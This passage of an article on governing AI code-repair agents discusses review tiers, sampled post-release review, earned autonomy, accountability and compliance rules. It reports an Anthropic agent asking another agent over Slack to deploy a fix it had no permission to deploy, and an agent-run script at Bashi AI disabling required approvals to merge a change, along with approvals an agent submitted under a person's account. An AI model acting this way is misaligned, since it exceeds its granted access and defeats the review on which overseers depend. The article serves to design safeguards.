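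The rule also assumes that a competent reviewer is available. For many of Replit's customers, *r* is close to zero, and the choice is between an unreviewed patch and a broken app. If the bug would otherwise last *T* hours, releasing the patch is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*LT* exceeds *pH*. For a small app that loses $5 an hour and would stay broken for two days, with the same 30 percent chance of a wrong patch, this is true only if *H* is below $560. An owner whose app holds customers' medical records should probably leave automatic publishing off and pay someone to read the patch.

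### Tiers by type of change

Teams are unlikely to estimate six numbers for every patch, but they can sort changes into tiers by how much harm a mistake could do and whether they could undo it.

| Type of change | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Display errors that are easy to reverse, such as a misaligned button | Automatic checks | A person reads a sample |
| Ordinary program logic with no lasting effects, such as a crash in a search page | Automatic checks, a reproduction test and a feature flag, if similar fixes have a good record; otherwise a reviewer | A person reads every patch within a working day |
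| Shared infrastructure, such as configuration, retries, time limits and database indexes | A reviewer who knows the system | The on-call engineer watches the rollout |
| Authentication, payments, private data and data migrations | A reviewer responsible for that code, plus a security check or a tested backup where relevant | The same person confirms the result |
| Safety-critical code, such as software in a medical device | The full approval process for the product; the agent only proposes changes | Formal monitoring |

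The tier should depend on what the patch can affect. A fix to how a shop displays prices belongs in the same tier as payment fixes if the function it changes also calculates what the customer pays.

Classifying changes also introduces mistakes. Vercel's model labels 8 percent of security changes as low risk. To reduce this danger, the company uses fixed rules that require a human reviewer for any change to protected files or to 100 or more files, regardless of the model's label. Athena Intel also sorts its agents' changes by potential damage, and it traces its first production incident with agents to a change it had wrongly treated as mechanical. When a fixed rule and a model disagree about a repair, the pipeline should use the stricter tier.

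### Review after release and earned autonomy

A person can also review a patch after it goes live. This avoids the delay and can still limit the harm from faults that do damage slowly, such as an insecure setting that no attacker has found yet. But it doesn't help once the patch has deleted a table or sent a message that customers have read, so it suits only the lower tiers.

Reading a sample of patches is mainly a way to measure the agent's performance. If a team reads a fifth of the patches and its reviewers catch 60 percent of the wrong ones they read, the team has a 12 percent chance of catching each wrong patch. After five wrong patches, it has only about a 47 percent chance of having caught at least one. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes weighting the sample by risk, so that reviewers read more of the patches where a mistake would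 do more harm.

The same records can help a team decide when to give an agent more freedom. Anthropic starts each new AI reviewer in shadow mode, in which it posts comments for people to approve, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. Vercel first ran its classifier silently and spent about three weeks adjusting it, then showed the labels to engineers, and finally let low-risk changes merge. A repair agent could likewise start by recording which patches it would have deployed, while people continue to review them all. The team could then release one narrow class of patches without review, such as fixes for missing-value crashes in pages that only display data.

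As with clean test runs, the record must include 59 patches without a failure to give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to give the same confidence that it is below 1 percent. A small company whose agent fixes five bugs of one type a month would need about a year to reach 59 patches and five years to reach 299. Such companies have to rely on the vendor's record with other customers, which is useful only if vendors publish failure rates by type of bug.

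Autonomy should also be easy to withdraw. Before its trial, Vercel decided to stop if the revert rate rose above 5.1 percent, three times the usual rate for the whole codebase. That limit was loose for low-risk changes, which had a revert rate of only 0.4 percent when reviewed. A better limit would be based on the normal rate for the same class of change.

An agent should probably return to shadow mode when its model is replaced, because its track record comes from the old model. Anthropic has an agent that investigates production alerts and sometimes writes a fix, but has no permission to deploy it. After a model upgrade, this agent messaged another Claude agent on Slack, on its own initiative, and asked it to push the fix. A human review step stopped the change. Clinton concludes that limits on an agent must also cover its access to other agents.

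### Who answers for an unreviewed patch

At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change remains accountable for it even if an AI approved it, and is expected to watch it go live and roll it back if necessary. When an agent starts and releases a patch by itself, no engineer has shipped it, so the team has to name someone accountable in advance. The obvious choice is the person who owns the service and agreed to automatic release for that class of fix. Open-source projects' policies also generally allow AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026).

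The records must also show who made the decision. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied this at Bashi AI, where Manji leads the engineering team. The company required someone other than a change's author to approve it before it could enter the main code. From 3 October 2026, all 263 changes in the study (excluding automatic dependency updates) met that rule. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, and nobody can now tell which.

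The agents could also change the rule, because they used an administrator's account. In late September, one script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the protection settings.

A team that wants an AI's approval to count should at least record it under the AI's own name. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced this option in September. It is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. For an automatic repair, the log should also contain the original alert, the diagnosis, the model version, the exact code tested, the rule that allowed the release, and the rollout results.

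Companies that sell to other businesses often need a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses how they protect customers' data. According to Manji, the relevant criterion, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way, but does not prescribe review by a second person. Vercel reads compliance rules the same way. Intercom sensibly consulted its auditors before it expanded automatic approval. Some companies set their own stricter rules, as Amazon did when it required peer review for production access.

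The law is more demanding in some industries. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems. For medical devices, US rules have incorporated ISO 13485 since February 2026. This quality standard requires manufacturers to review, verify and approve design changes before implementing them. Both texts predate agents that can approve code, so a company should ask its regulator or auditor before it treats an AI's approval as sufficient.

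Urgent repairs may qualify for separate treatment, since CC8.1 has provisions for emergency changes. Manji expects auditors to distinguish a change approved afterwards under a recorded emergency procedure from one that nobody approved. A company could write such a procedure for its repair agent, listing the types of fix covered and who must review each fix the next morning.
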